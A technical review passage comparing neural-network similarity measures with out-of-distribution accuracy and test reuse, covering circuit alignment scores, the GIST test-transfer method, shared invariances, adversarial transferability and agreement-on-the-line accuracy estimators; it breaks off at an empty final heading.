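*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger link between internal structure and accuracy on shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. Its method compares the parts of a single model that handle different kinds of data, rather than two separate models.

They used PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained 48 networks with four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation (methods meant to prevent overfitting). Each network learned from three styles, and its accuracy on the fourth was the quantity to predict. For each class and each training style, they extracted a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that produces the network's predictions for that class. They then scored how alike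 the circuits are as graphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the circuit alignment score is

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles and circuits for different classes average 0.3, the score is the difference, 0.5. A network scores high if it recognises dogs in similar ways in photographs and paintings, but recognises horses in a different way.

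CAS had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style. Scores that used CKA, SVCCA (another variant of canonical correlation analysis) and RSA to compare the same networks across styles reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. On two other image collections, CAS reached 0.82 and 0.79. It requires training images in several styles, but none in the new style.

None of these figures shows whether two models with similar activations make similar mistakes. Two networks could both have stable circuits, and therefore similar accuracy, but fail on different images. CAS is an alternative to estimating accuracy from agreement between models, but it does not directly predict one model's mistakes from another's.

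Banerjee and colleagues also prove that scores estimated from $M$ randomly drawn styles put two networks in the wrong order with probability at most $\sigma^2/(Mm^2)$, where $m$ is the true difference between the networks' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across styles. PACS leaves only three styles for computing the score, so if $m$ equals $\sigma$, the bound is one third. The bound applies only to the order of the scores. To connect it to the order of the accuracies, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a network with higher accuracy on shifted data always has a higher true score. They prove a related result only for networks with perfect accuracy and otherwise rely on the observed correlations. Since the observed correlation of 0.88 is less than 1, the assumption can be exactly true only if the remaining errors come from estimating the score with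 so few styles. The theorem does not guarantee that the score will still track accuracy for a new kind of data or network, and checking that requires labels.

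## Reusing tests generated for one network on another

Tambon and colleagues propose GIST, a method that uses similarity between networks to choose which existing tests to run on a new one. Evaluating GIST directly checks whether similar networks have similar faults, because similarity has to predict the faults themselves.

The tests come from generators, which alter starting inputs until a particular network gives a wrong answer. Testers have to repeat this search for every new model, and in these experiments it took about 2,000 to 14,000 seconds per network. GIST is designed to recover as much as possible of the test set that a new search would have produced, using sets already generated for other networks.

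Tambon and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 50 language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each group has five architectures, with ten random seeds per architecture. The image classifiers are VGG16, VGG19, PreResNet20, PreResNet110 and DenseNet, and the language models are BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra. The study used three generators to search for test inputs. The first, fuzzing, makes small changes to an image's pixels. The second varies the features of artificial images produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN). The third replaces words in a review while trying to preserve grammar and meaning. Each search produced 1,000 images or about 400 reviews. All searches of the same kind began from the same inputs, so differences between the resulting sets come mainly from differences between the networks.

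### What an old test set covers

The main measure is fault-type coverage. Tambon and colleagues run the new network on all the generated sets and keep the inputs that it gets wrong. They compress the features and labels of these inputs to fewer dimensions and cluster the inputs into fault types. Let $F_{\text{own}}$ be the fault types that the network's own test set reveals, and $F_{\text{old}}$ those that an old set reveals. Then

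$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F_{\text{old}} \cap F_{\text{own}}|}{|F_{\text{own}}|}$$

Suppose the network's own tests reveal 50 fault types and an old set reveals 30, of which 18 are among the 50. Coverage is 18/50, or 36%. The other 12 types don't count, although they are real failures that the new search missed. Coverage also doesn't depend on how many failures of each type the old set causes, so a set that causes 500 failures of one type scores lower than a set that causes ten failures of ten different types.

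To check that a cluster has a common cause, Tambon and colleagues retrained a network on 85% of the cluster's inputs. If the cause is shared, the retrained network should also get the remaining 15% right, but not the inputs in other clusters. On fuzzed images, the retrained networks got 45% to 100% of the remaining inputs right, and at most 12% of the inputs in other clusters. The separation was less clear on GAN images, where retraining corrected only 33% of the remaining inputs in one cluster. On film reviews, retraining corrected at least 83% of the remaining inputs, but also up to 55% of those in other clusters. The text clusters are therefore a less reliable guide to causes, because with only two classes, a change that flips the answers in one cluster can easily correct another.

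Neuron coverage is a cheaper alternative. For each monitored neuron $n$, one takes the range of its activations on the training data and divides it into sections. A test set covers a section if one of its inputs produces an activation there. If $S_n^{\text{own}}$ and $S_n^{\text{old}}$ are the sections that the two sets cover, the measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_n |S_n^{\text{old}} \cap S_n^{\text{own}}|}{\sum_n |S_n^{\text{own}}|}$$

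where the old set contributes only inputs on which the new network fails. If a neuron's range has five sections, the network's own tests cover the first, second and fifth, and the old failing inputs cover the second and third, then one section out of three overlaps. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that several studies doubt whether neuron coverage is a good guide to the quality of tests. It records which activations occurred, and two failures with different causes can fall in the same section.

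### Holding out one network at a time

Coverage depends on the network's own test set, so nobody can compute it for a network that has none. GIST therefore has an offline phase, in which Tambon and colleagues treat each network they have already tested as if it were new. For one of the DistilBERT networks, the procedure is as follows:

1. They set aside all ten DistilBERT networks, because a tester with a truly new model would have no others of its type. This leaves 40 reference models, ten each of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra.
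2. They compute the similarity between the held-out network and each reference model on the training reviews.
3. They compute how much of the held-out network's own test set each of the 40 reference sets covers. This is possible only because the held-out network's tests do in fact exist.
4. They compare the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. It equals the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

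For DistilBERT, the median $\tau$ over the ten seeds was 0.63 when similarity was measured by output divergence, the symmetrical Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predicted probabilities. If there are no ties, this means that the more similar of two reference models had the better test set in about 81% of the 780 pairs that the forty reference models form.

They repeat this for every network and similarity measure, and accept a measure as a proxy if the correlation is high enough for enough of the networks. In the online phase, when the network is really new, the user carries out only the second step and then runs the test sets of the most similar reference models.

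### No measure worked everywhere

The next table gives the lowest and highest median correlation with fault-type coverage among the five architectures. A positive value means that more similar models had more useful tests.

| Measure | Film reviews | GAN images | Fuzzed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.03 to 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.48 | −0.22 to 0.55 |
| CKA | 0.03 to 0.56 | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.45 |
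| Procrustes | −0.23 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.46 |
| Difference in accuracy | 0.00 to 0.42 | −0.25 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.13 to 0.25 | −0.22 to 0.31 |
| Output divergence | 0.45 to 0.63 | −0.12 to 0.26 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

Output divergence worked well for all five language models. PWCCA worked best for GAN images, but its correlation of 0.25 means that the more similar model had the better tests in only about 62% of pairs. For fuzzed images, PWCCA's correlation was 0.43 to 0.55 on four architectures but −0.22 on PreResNet20, where the more similar model had the better tests in less than half of pairs.

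The failure on PreResNet20 depends on what the tests should cover. Fuzzed tests from the two VGG architectures covered most of its fault types, while those from PreResNet110 and DenseNet covered most of its neuron sections. PWCCA correlated with neuron coverage at 0.36 for this network, so it probably ranked PreResNet110 and DenseNet as the closest models, which suits neuron coverage but not fault coverage.

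A user whose new network was a PreResNet20 would probably not have learned from the offline phase that PWCCA works poorly on that architecture. PWCCA had a correlation of at least 0.43 on the other four architectures, so it would have looked like a dependable proxy. Holding out known models shows how a measure performs on architectures in the collection, but it may perform worse on the new model.

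Tambon and colleagues report that most of the correlations for the best measures are statistically significant. But their significance test treats the 40 reference models as independent, and they are ten closely related copies of each of four architectures. If copies of the same architecture have similar test sets, the correlation depends mostly on how the four architectures are ranked, and a random ranking of four would be perfect one time in 24. The result for output divergence on text is convincing mainly because the measure worked for all five architectures.

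### Similarity against random choice

A tester needs to know how much better the chosen tests are than tests picked at random. Tambon and colleagues took the test set of the most similar reference model and counted how many of the other sets covered more fault types. On average, half of the other sets would do better than a randomly chosen one. When similarity was measured by output divergence on text, only 7% to 14% did better. With PWCCA, 0% to 35% did better on GAN images and 6% to 18% on fuzzed images, except for PreResNet20, where 62% did. The PreResNet20 result contradicts their statement that selecting by similarity always beats random selection.

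Choosing the reference model with the closest accuracy worked poorly. On GAN images, for four of the five architectures, that model's test set covered fewer fault types than more than half of the other sets. On text, sets chosen by closest accuracy covered 26% to 31% of fault types on average, compared with 33% to 40% for sets chosen by output divergence.

A single transferred set, chosen with the recommended measures, covered only about 20% to 45% of fault types. Combining several sets covers more, and Tambon and colleagues tried two rules for choosing them. One takes the sets of the most similar reference models overall. The other takes the set of the most similar model of each architecture, starting with the closest architecture. The table below gives median results for four sets, and its last column comes from 30 random selections for each network.

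| Network under test | Tests | Most similar overall | Most similar of each architecture | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Fuzzed images | 81.1% | 77.1% | 76.9% |
| PreResNet110 | Fuzzed images | 71.7% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| DenseNet | GAN images | 65.7% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| XLNet | Film reviews | 61.7% | 76.8% | 68.3% |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | 61.4% | 76.3% | 70.1% |

Across all the architectures, four sets chosen by the better rule covered roughly 60% to 80% of fault types. That rule gained only a little over random selection, at most about four percentage points on fuzzed images, one to five on GAN images and five to nine on text.

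On text, taking the four most similar models overall did worse than random selection for all five architectures. The most similar models often share an architecture, and for text, test sets from the same architecture tend to reveal the same fault types, so the later sets add little to the first. GAN test sets did not group by architecture in this way in the example that Tambon and colleagues examined, so taking several from one architecture was less of a disadvantage.

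Most of the gain on text with four sets may come from variety of architecture rather than similarity. Only four architectures remain after the held-out one is removed, so the rule that picks one model of each always uses all four. Similarity only determines which of each architecture's ten seeds to use. Picking one random seed of each architecture would be a fairer comparison, but Tambon and colleagues did not report this. The results for two sets are better evidence for similarity, because the rule then has to choose two of the four architectures. It beat random selection on text by 9 to 14 points, though variety can explain part of this gain too, since two random sets come from the same architecture 23% of the time.

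These figures are also somewhat optimistic because Tambon and colleagues chose the measures and judged the rules on the same networks. They also tried one further network, PreResNet1202, which needs about ten times as much computation as PreResNet110. Generating 1,000 fuzzed images for it took 40,000 seconds, and four transferred sets covered more than 70% of its fault types. Transfer can therefore save a lot of time on a large network, but this result doesn't show that similarity helped, since four random sets covered 72% of PreResNet110's fault types.

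### When reuse saves time

For fault types, the offline phase took about 9,800 seconds for fuzzing, 11,700 for the GAN and 12,800 for text. Most of the time went into clustering. The online phase then took at most about 30 seconds per network. To weigh this saving against the loss of coverage, Tambon and colleagues define an efficiency index, which for $n$ new networks is

$$r = \text{coverage} \times \frac{n\,T_{\text{generate}}}{T_{\text{GIST}}}$$

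where $T_{\text{generate}}$ is the time that the generator needs for one network and $T_{\text{GIST}}$ is the total time for the offline and online phases. Reuse is worthwhile by this standard if $r$ exceeds 1. With 75% coverage and 13,000 seconds to generate text tests, $r$ is about 0.76 for one new network and 1.5 for two. Tambon and colleagues put the break-even point at two to four networks, although GAN tests need more networks than the other kinds. Neuron coverage requires no clustering, so reuse can pay off for a single network.

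The index gives the same score for finding half of the fault types in half the time as for finding all of them in the full time, which would not satisfy someone testing a safety-critical system. It also leaves out the time needed to train the reference models and generate their tests. Fuzzing all 50 image classifiers takes at least 100,000 seconds, so GIST saves time only for someone who already has the models and their tests.

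For small networks, it is even simpler to run every old test and skip the selection. The 40 reference sets for an image classifier contain 40,000 images in total, and their labels are known. Running them all would take less work than selecting with GIST, which computes similarity by running the new network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Tambon and colleagues recognise that a user could run everything, but argue that selection matters when the network takes a lot of compute to run or when the user wants a small set for retraining.

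### Whether similar networks generate similar inputs

Tambon and colleagues also expect a generator to produce similar inputs for similar networks, but work on another kind of generated input suggests that ordinary similarity scores predict this poorly. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) describes two imaginary networks that recognise cats, one by their ears and the other by their tails. Ears and tails usually appear together in photographs, so the networks' CKA is high. To separate the two features, Jones adjusts the pixels in a picture of a toucan until the tail network's activations match those for a photograph of a cat. The result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which the other network's ear detector does not respond to.

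Such pictures are called inverted images. Jones compared nine ImageNet architectures and found an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower similarity on inverted ones. The underlying paper, *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022), also reports that networks became more alike as their adversarial robustness increased. An adversarially robust network resists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which adds these examples to the training data.

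*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar test. Starting from random pixels, the test searches for images $X'$ that network A represents almost exactly as it represents ordinary images $X$. It then computes the CKA between network B's activations for $X$ and for $X'$. The score is high if B shares A's invariances, meaning that changes to the input that leave A's activations the same also leave B's the same. The paper applies the test to pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. In the last two columns, the first figure is for images generated with one network and the second is for images generated with the other.

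| Training of the two networks | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance | Same answer on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 52%, 35% |
| Both adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 89%, 90% |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41, 0.51 | 14%, 56% |

CKA is slightly higher for the two ordinary networks than for the two robust ones, although the ordinary networks agree far less often on the generated images. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that A represents like the originals but B does not, shared invariance fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the robust one. Networks made robust by different versions of adversarial training had shared invariance of only around 0.5, despite similar accuracy and robustness.

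Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found further evidence that each network learns invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires. They generated images and sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural photograph or a recording of speech. When they matched the activations in a network's last stages, the images often looked like noise, and people recognised them hardly better than chance. How well other networks recognised the images and sounds was a good predictor of how well people did.

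These generated images show which changes a network ignores rather than where it fails, so they aren't tests. But a fuzzer also exploits one network's particular sensitivities when it alters an image. If even two networks with the same architecture but different seeds differ so much on generated inputs, it is less surprising that a single transferred test set misses more than half of the fault types.

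Making networks more robust may not solve this problem, even though robust networks share more invariances. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that as robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed more on inverted images but less on ordinary ones. Their activations on ordinary ImageNet photographs became more similar, but for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of four similarity measures rose significantly.

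Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement on ImageNet to the final classification layer. When they replaced this layer in the most robust networks with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more, even though they became less accurate. GIST's representational measures stop just before this layer, which may be one reason output divergence worked better than CKA or PWCCA on text.

### Adversarial examples as a measure of similarity

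One can also turn the question round and measure similarity by how well one network's generated failures work on another. Researchers have studied this since 2014, when, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined whether adversarial examples for one network also fool others. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, made the success rate into a similarity score. They take the images that networks A and B both classify correctly and alter each one to fool A and, separately, to fool B. If $f_{A\to B}$ is the share of A's adversarial examples that also fool B, the score is

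$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\left(100 \times \frac{f_{A\to B} + f_{B\to A}}{2}\right)$$

with a small minimum value inside the logarithm in case no example transfers. Two identical networks score $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ if the attack always succeeds.

Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet architectures with accuracies between 79% and 83%. To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, they also compared many versions of two of them, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S. The percentages below are success rates converted back from the average scores. They are approximate because an average of logarithms is not the logarithm of an average.

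| What differs | Average score | Share fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4.23 (ResNet-50), 4.21 (ViT-S) | 69%, 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05, 4.22 | 57%, 68% |
| Training method, such as augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27, 3.44 | 26%, 31% |
| Architecture | 2.73 | 15% |

An adversarial example fools a network with the same architecture but a different random seed about two times in three, and a network with a different architecture only about one time in seven. The type of architecture, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layers mattered about as much as basic components such as the activation function.

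Hwang and colleagues report that pairs with higher scores also tend to make ordinary errors on the same images. When they averaged the outputs of each of the 2,346 possible pairs of the 69 networks, the error rate fell less for pairs that were more similar. But the correlation was only −0.32, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how much a pair gains. The score would also be an impractical proxy for GIST, because computing it in full requires attacking the new network, and reusing tests is meant to avoid that kind of search.

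Hwang's results suggest that GIST was evaluated on the harder kind of transfer, between networks of different types. Tambon and colleagues excluded reference models of the same type as the network under test, reasoning that a tester with a new type of model would have none. But many developers retrain the same architecture with a new seed or slightly different settings. Old tests should transfer much better in that case, and the developer would not need a similarity measure to choose which to run.

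## Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data that differs from the training data

Shared errors make old tests reusable, but they distort accuracy estimates that are based on agreement between networks. They can be very common on shifted data, as Jiang and colleagues found when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons. A more flexible method uses labelled data of the original kind to measure how accuracy relates to agreement, instead of assuming that the disagreement rate equals the error rate. It then uses agreement on the shifted data to estimate how far accuracy has fallen.

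### Accuracies on a line

The method builds on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. For CIFAR-10 models, $R^2$ was at least 0.99 on two newly collected test sets (CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2), on CINIC-10 and on images with artificial fog. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line but not away from it.

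The line is straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes as large as a rise from 50% to 61%.

Some shifts produce no such line. On Camelyon17, where the model must find tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Other shifts produce more than one line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

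If the line is known, a model's accuracy on the original data is enough to predict its accuracy on the shifted data. But drawing the line this way requires labels for the shifted data.

### Fitting the line without labels

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way round this. They plotted pairs of networks instead of single networks, using each pair's agreement rates on the original and the shifted data. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the pairs' agreement rates usually lay on nearly the same line. The table gives the slope and intercept of each line after the probit transform.

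| Shifted data | Accuracy line | $R^2$ | Agreement line | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected test set) | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.995 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
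| Photographs from new wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

The agreement and accuracy lines seem to match only for neural networks, which need not share an architecture. For pairs of random forests or other older classifiers, agreement rates sometimes also fell on a line, but it was different from the line for their accuracies.

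A user can fit the agreement line without labels for the shifted data and treat it as the accuracy line. The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two estimators, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks for the task and measure the accuracy of each on labelled original data that it did not train on.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the agreement rate on the original data and on the shifted data.
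3. Apply the probit transform to all these rates.
4. Fit a line through the pairs by least squares, which gives a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$. If the points are too scattered, stop, because accuracies probably don't lie on a line either.
5. Estimate each network's accuracy on the shifted data as $\Phi(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + b)$, where $A$ is its accuracy on the original data.

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept −0.4, and a network has 90% accuracy on the original data. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4 = 0.75. Since $\Phi(0.75)$ is about 0.77, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 77%.

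If two such networks agree on 93% of the original inputs, this line predicts that they will agree on about 82% of the shifted ones. Using agreement as a direct estimate of accuracy would then give 82%, which is five points too high if the line is right. ALine avoids this error because it also uses the labelled original data, on which agreement already overstated accuracy.

ALine-S gives two networks with the same original accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them has begun to disagree with all the others. The second estimator, ALine-D, uses each network's own agreement rates. Let $A_i$ be network $i$'s accuracy on the original data, $G_{ij}$ its agreement with network $j$ there, and $A'_i$ and $G'_{ij}$ the same quantities on the shifted data. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the intercept cancels and

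$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A'_i) + \Phi^{-1}(A'_j)}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G'_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_i) + \Phi^{-1}(A_j)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G_{ij})\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured except $a$, which comes from the fitted line. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks give three equations for three unknown accuracies. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the least-squares fit.

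Suppose three networks each have 90% accuracy on the original data, and each pair agrees on 90% of it. The bracket is then zero. On the shifted data, networks 1 and 2 agree on 80% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 75%, and 2 and 3 on 70%. Solving the three equations gives estimated accuracies of about 84%, 76% and 64%. ALine-S would estimate the same accuracy for all three.

Either way, the method assumes that a shift doesn't make networks share a much larger part of their errors. By the accounting identity, two networks with the same error rate $e$ have $(s+w)/e = 2 - \text{Dis}/e$, where $s$ is the share of inputs that both get wrong and $w$ is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. This ratio is 0 if they are never wrong together and 2 if they always give the same wrong answers. In the example with 93% agreement, it is 1.30 on the original data, and the line implies 1.22 on the shifted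 data. For Jiang and colleagues' networks on cartoons, it was about 1.69. If the ratio rises that much under a shift, the method will greatly overestimate the networks' accuracy.

A user with only one network can still apply the method. Baek and colleagues saved copies of a single network at intervals during training and treated them as the collection. The estimates were off by 2.2 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 for ImageNetV2.

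### Why the points might fall on a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that explains the probit transform. There are two equally common classes, and the inputs of each form a Gaussian cloud, centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$, scaled to unit length, has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The probit of its accuracy is therefore $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$, the strength of the signal it picks up relative to the noise. Now suppose the shift multiplies the centre by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also moves the centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new probit is

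$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the second term is close to zero. All classifiers then lie on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

The argument depends on the noise keeping its shape. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The model is still incomplete, because it predicts an intercept of about zero, whereas most of the good fits in Baek and colleagues' table have intercepts between −0.2 and −0.3.

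Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the similarity of the models' errors instead. Suppose a more accurate model gets right everything a less accurate one does. For three models, the inputs then fall into four groups, in order of difficulty: those all three get right, those only the worst gets wrong, those only the best gets right, and those all three get wrong. The shares of inputs in the two middle groups equal the accuracy gaps between the worst and middle models and between the middle and best models. If a shift changes both shares by roughly the same factor, the three points stay close to a line.

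Real models come fairly close to this ordering. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on less than 5%. Mania and Sra illustrate why the ordering matters with a hypothetical shift about as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and independent errors could end up at 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the 70% model 16 points off the line through the other two. If the models were perfectly ordered, a shift of that size could put it at most 5.5 points off the line.

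Similarity between models therefore helps make accuracy predictable, even though it makes agreement a poor direct measure of accuracy. But the ordering alone is not enough. If the shift turned nearly all of one middle group into the other, ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could move to 50%, 90% and 90%. Ruling that out again requires labels, to show which shifted inputs each model gets right. Mania and Sra also suggest that a model unlike the earlier ones can fall off the line. They give CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with captions, as a likely example.

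These explanations concern accuracy and don't say why agreement should follow the same line. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, analyse agreement directly, in a simplified network that predicts a number. Its first layer has random weights that never change, and only the second layer learns. They measure disagreement by the average squared difference, as Eaton and colleagues do. What happens depends on how the networks differ:

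- If the networks have different random weights, disagreement on shifted data is an exact linear function of disagreement on the original data. This holds whether or not they share their training data, provided that the first layer has more units than there are training examples and that training includes no regularisation.
- With regularisation, the relation is only approximately linear.
- If the networks share their random weights and differ only in training data, there is no line.

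Where the line exists, it has the same slope as the line for test error, as Baek and colleagues observed. But the intercepts can differ, and the error line's intercept depends on label noise. So in this model, agreement can be used to estimate the slope of the error line, but not always its intercept.

### Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks that were trained separately. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and fine-tune it lightly for their task. Copies fine-tuned from the same model have so much in common that they might agree even where they are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: giving each one new random starting weights for the final layer, a different order of the training data,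 or a different subset of the data.

Varying the random starting weights was the source of diversity that reliably produced the matching line, even for linear classifiers trained on CLIP's activations with only ten labelled CIFAR-10 images per class. Varying the training data helped less. Lee and colleagues' theory has the same pattern, since networks with different data but the same random weights do not follow a line. The parallel is loose because the random weights in the theory are in the first layer and never change.

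### Agreement against confidence

The main alternative to agreement uses a single model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Average confidence equals accuracy if the model is calibrated, but models are often overconfident on shifted data. Difference of confidences (DoC) therefore starts from the accuracy on the original data and subtracts the drop in average confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If a model is 90% accurate on the original data and 90% of its answers there have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 75% of its answers on the shifted data exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

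Baek and colleagues compared their method with these. The numbers are average errors in percentage points, and "plain agreement" uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
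| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

Using the line instead of the raw agreement rate makes a large difference. Where the linear relationship holds, ALine is only slightly more accurate than ATC, except on models with low accuracy, where ATC does worse. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D also beats earlier methods where there is no linear relationship. That is true for Camelyon17, but on the wildlife photographs average confidence had an error of 4.5 points, slightly smaller than ALine-D's.

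The broadest comparison is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 29 shifted datasets, 1,444 trained models and ten methods, including agreement-on-the-line. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues compute the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and they consider a method effective if this correlation exceeds 0.7. The correlation doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the true accuracies.

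By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. ATC managed 19. COTT, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities on the shifted data are from the class frequencies in the original data, managed 18. Averaged over all the datasets, ATC and agreement are practically tied, at 0.68 and 0.67. They often fail in different places:

| Shifted data | Agreement | ATC | COTT |
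|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| PACS (new style of picture) | 0.909 | 0.708 | 0.636 |
| DomainNet (new styles, 345 classes) | 0.433 | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| Blond men in a hair-colour task (CelebA) | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 |
| Sick women in a chest X-ray task (CheXpert) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 |

On Camelyon17, the models ranked highest by agreement tended to be the least accurate. The two rows above it involve spurious correlations. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently misclassify blond men. Yu and colleagues suspect that such clues cause the failures, because the methods they tried did much better on single classes of PACS, which are equally narrow groups but have no misleading clue.

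ODP-Bench also bears on the dispute about calibration. Jiang and colleagues' theorem that disagreement equals test error requires a calibrated ensemble. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches, than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, but agreement ranked the models better on the cells, with a correlation of 0.979 against 0.926. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about when agreement equals accuracy. A ranking stays correct if agreement overstates every model's accuracy by a similar amount.

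High rank correlations are weaker evidence for agreement than they look. If accuracy on the shifted data rises in a line with accuracy on the original data, a user can rank the models by their original accuracy without measuring agreement. ALine-S always gives this same ranking when its slope is positive. None of the ten methods in ODP-Bench uses original accuracy alone, so the benchmark doesn't show how much agreement improves on it.

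### Newer rivals

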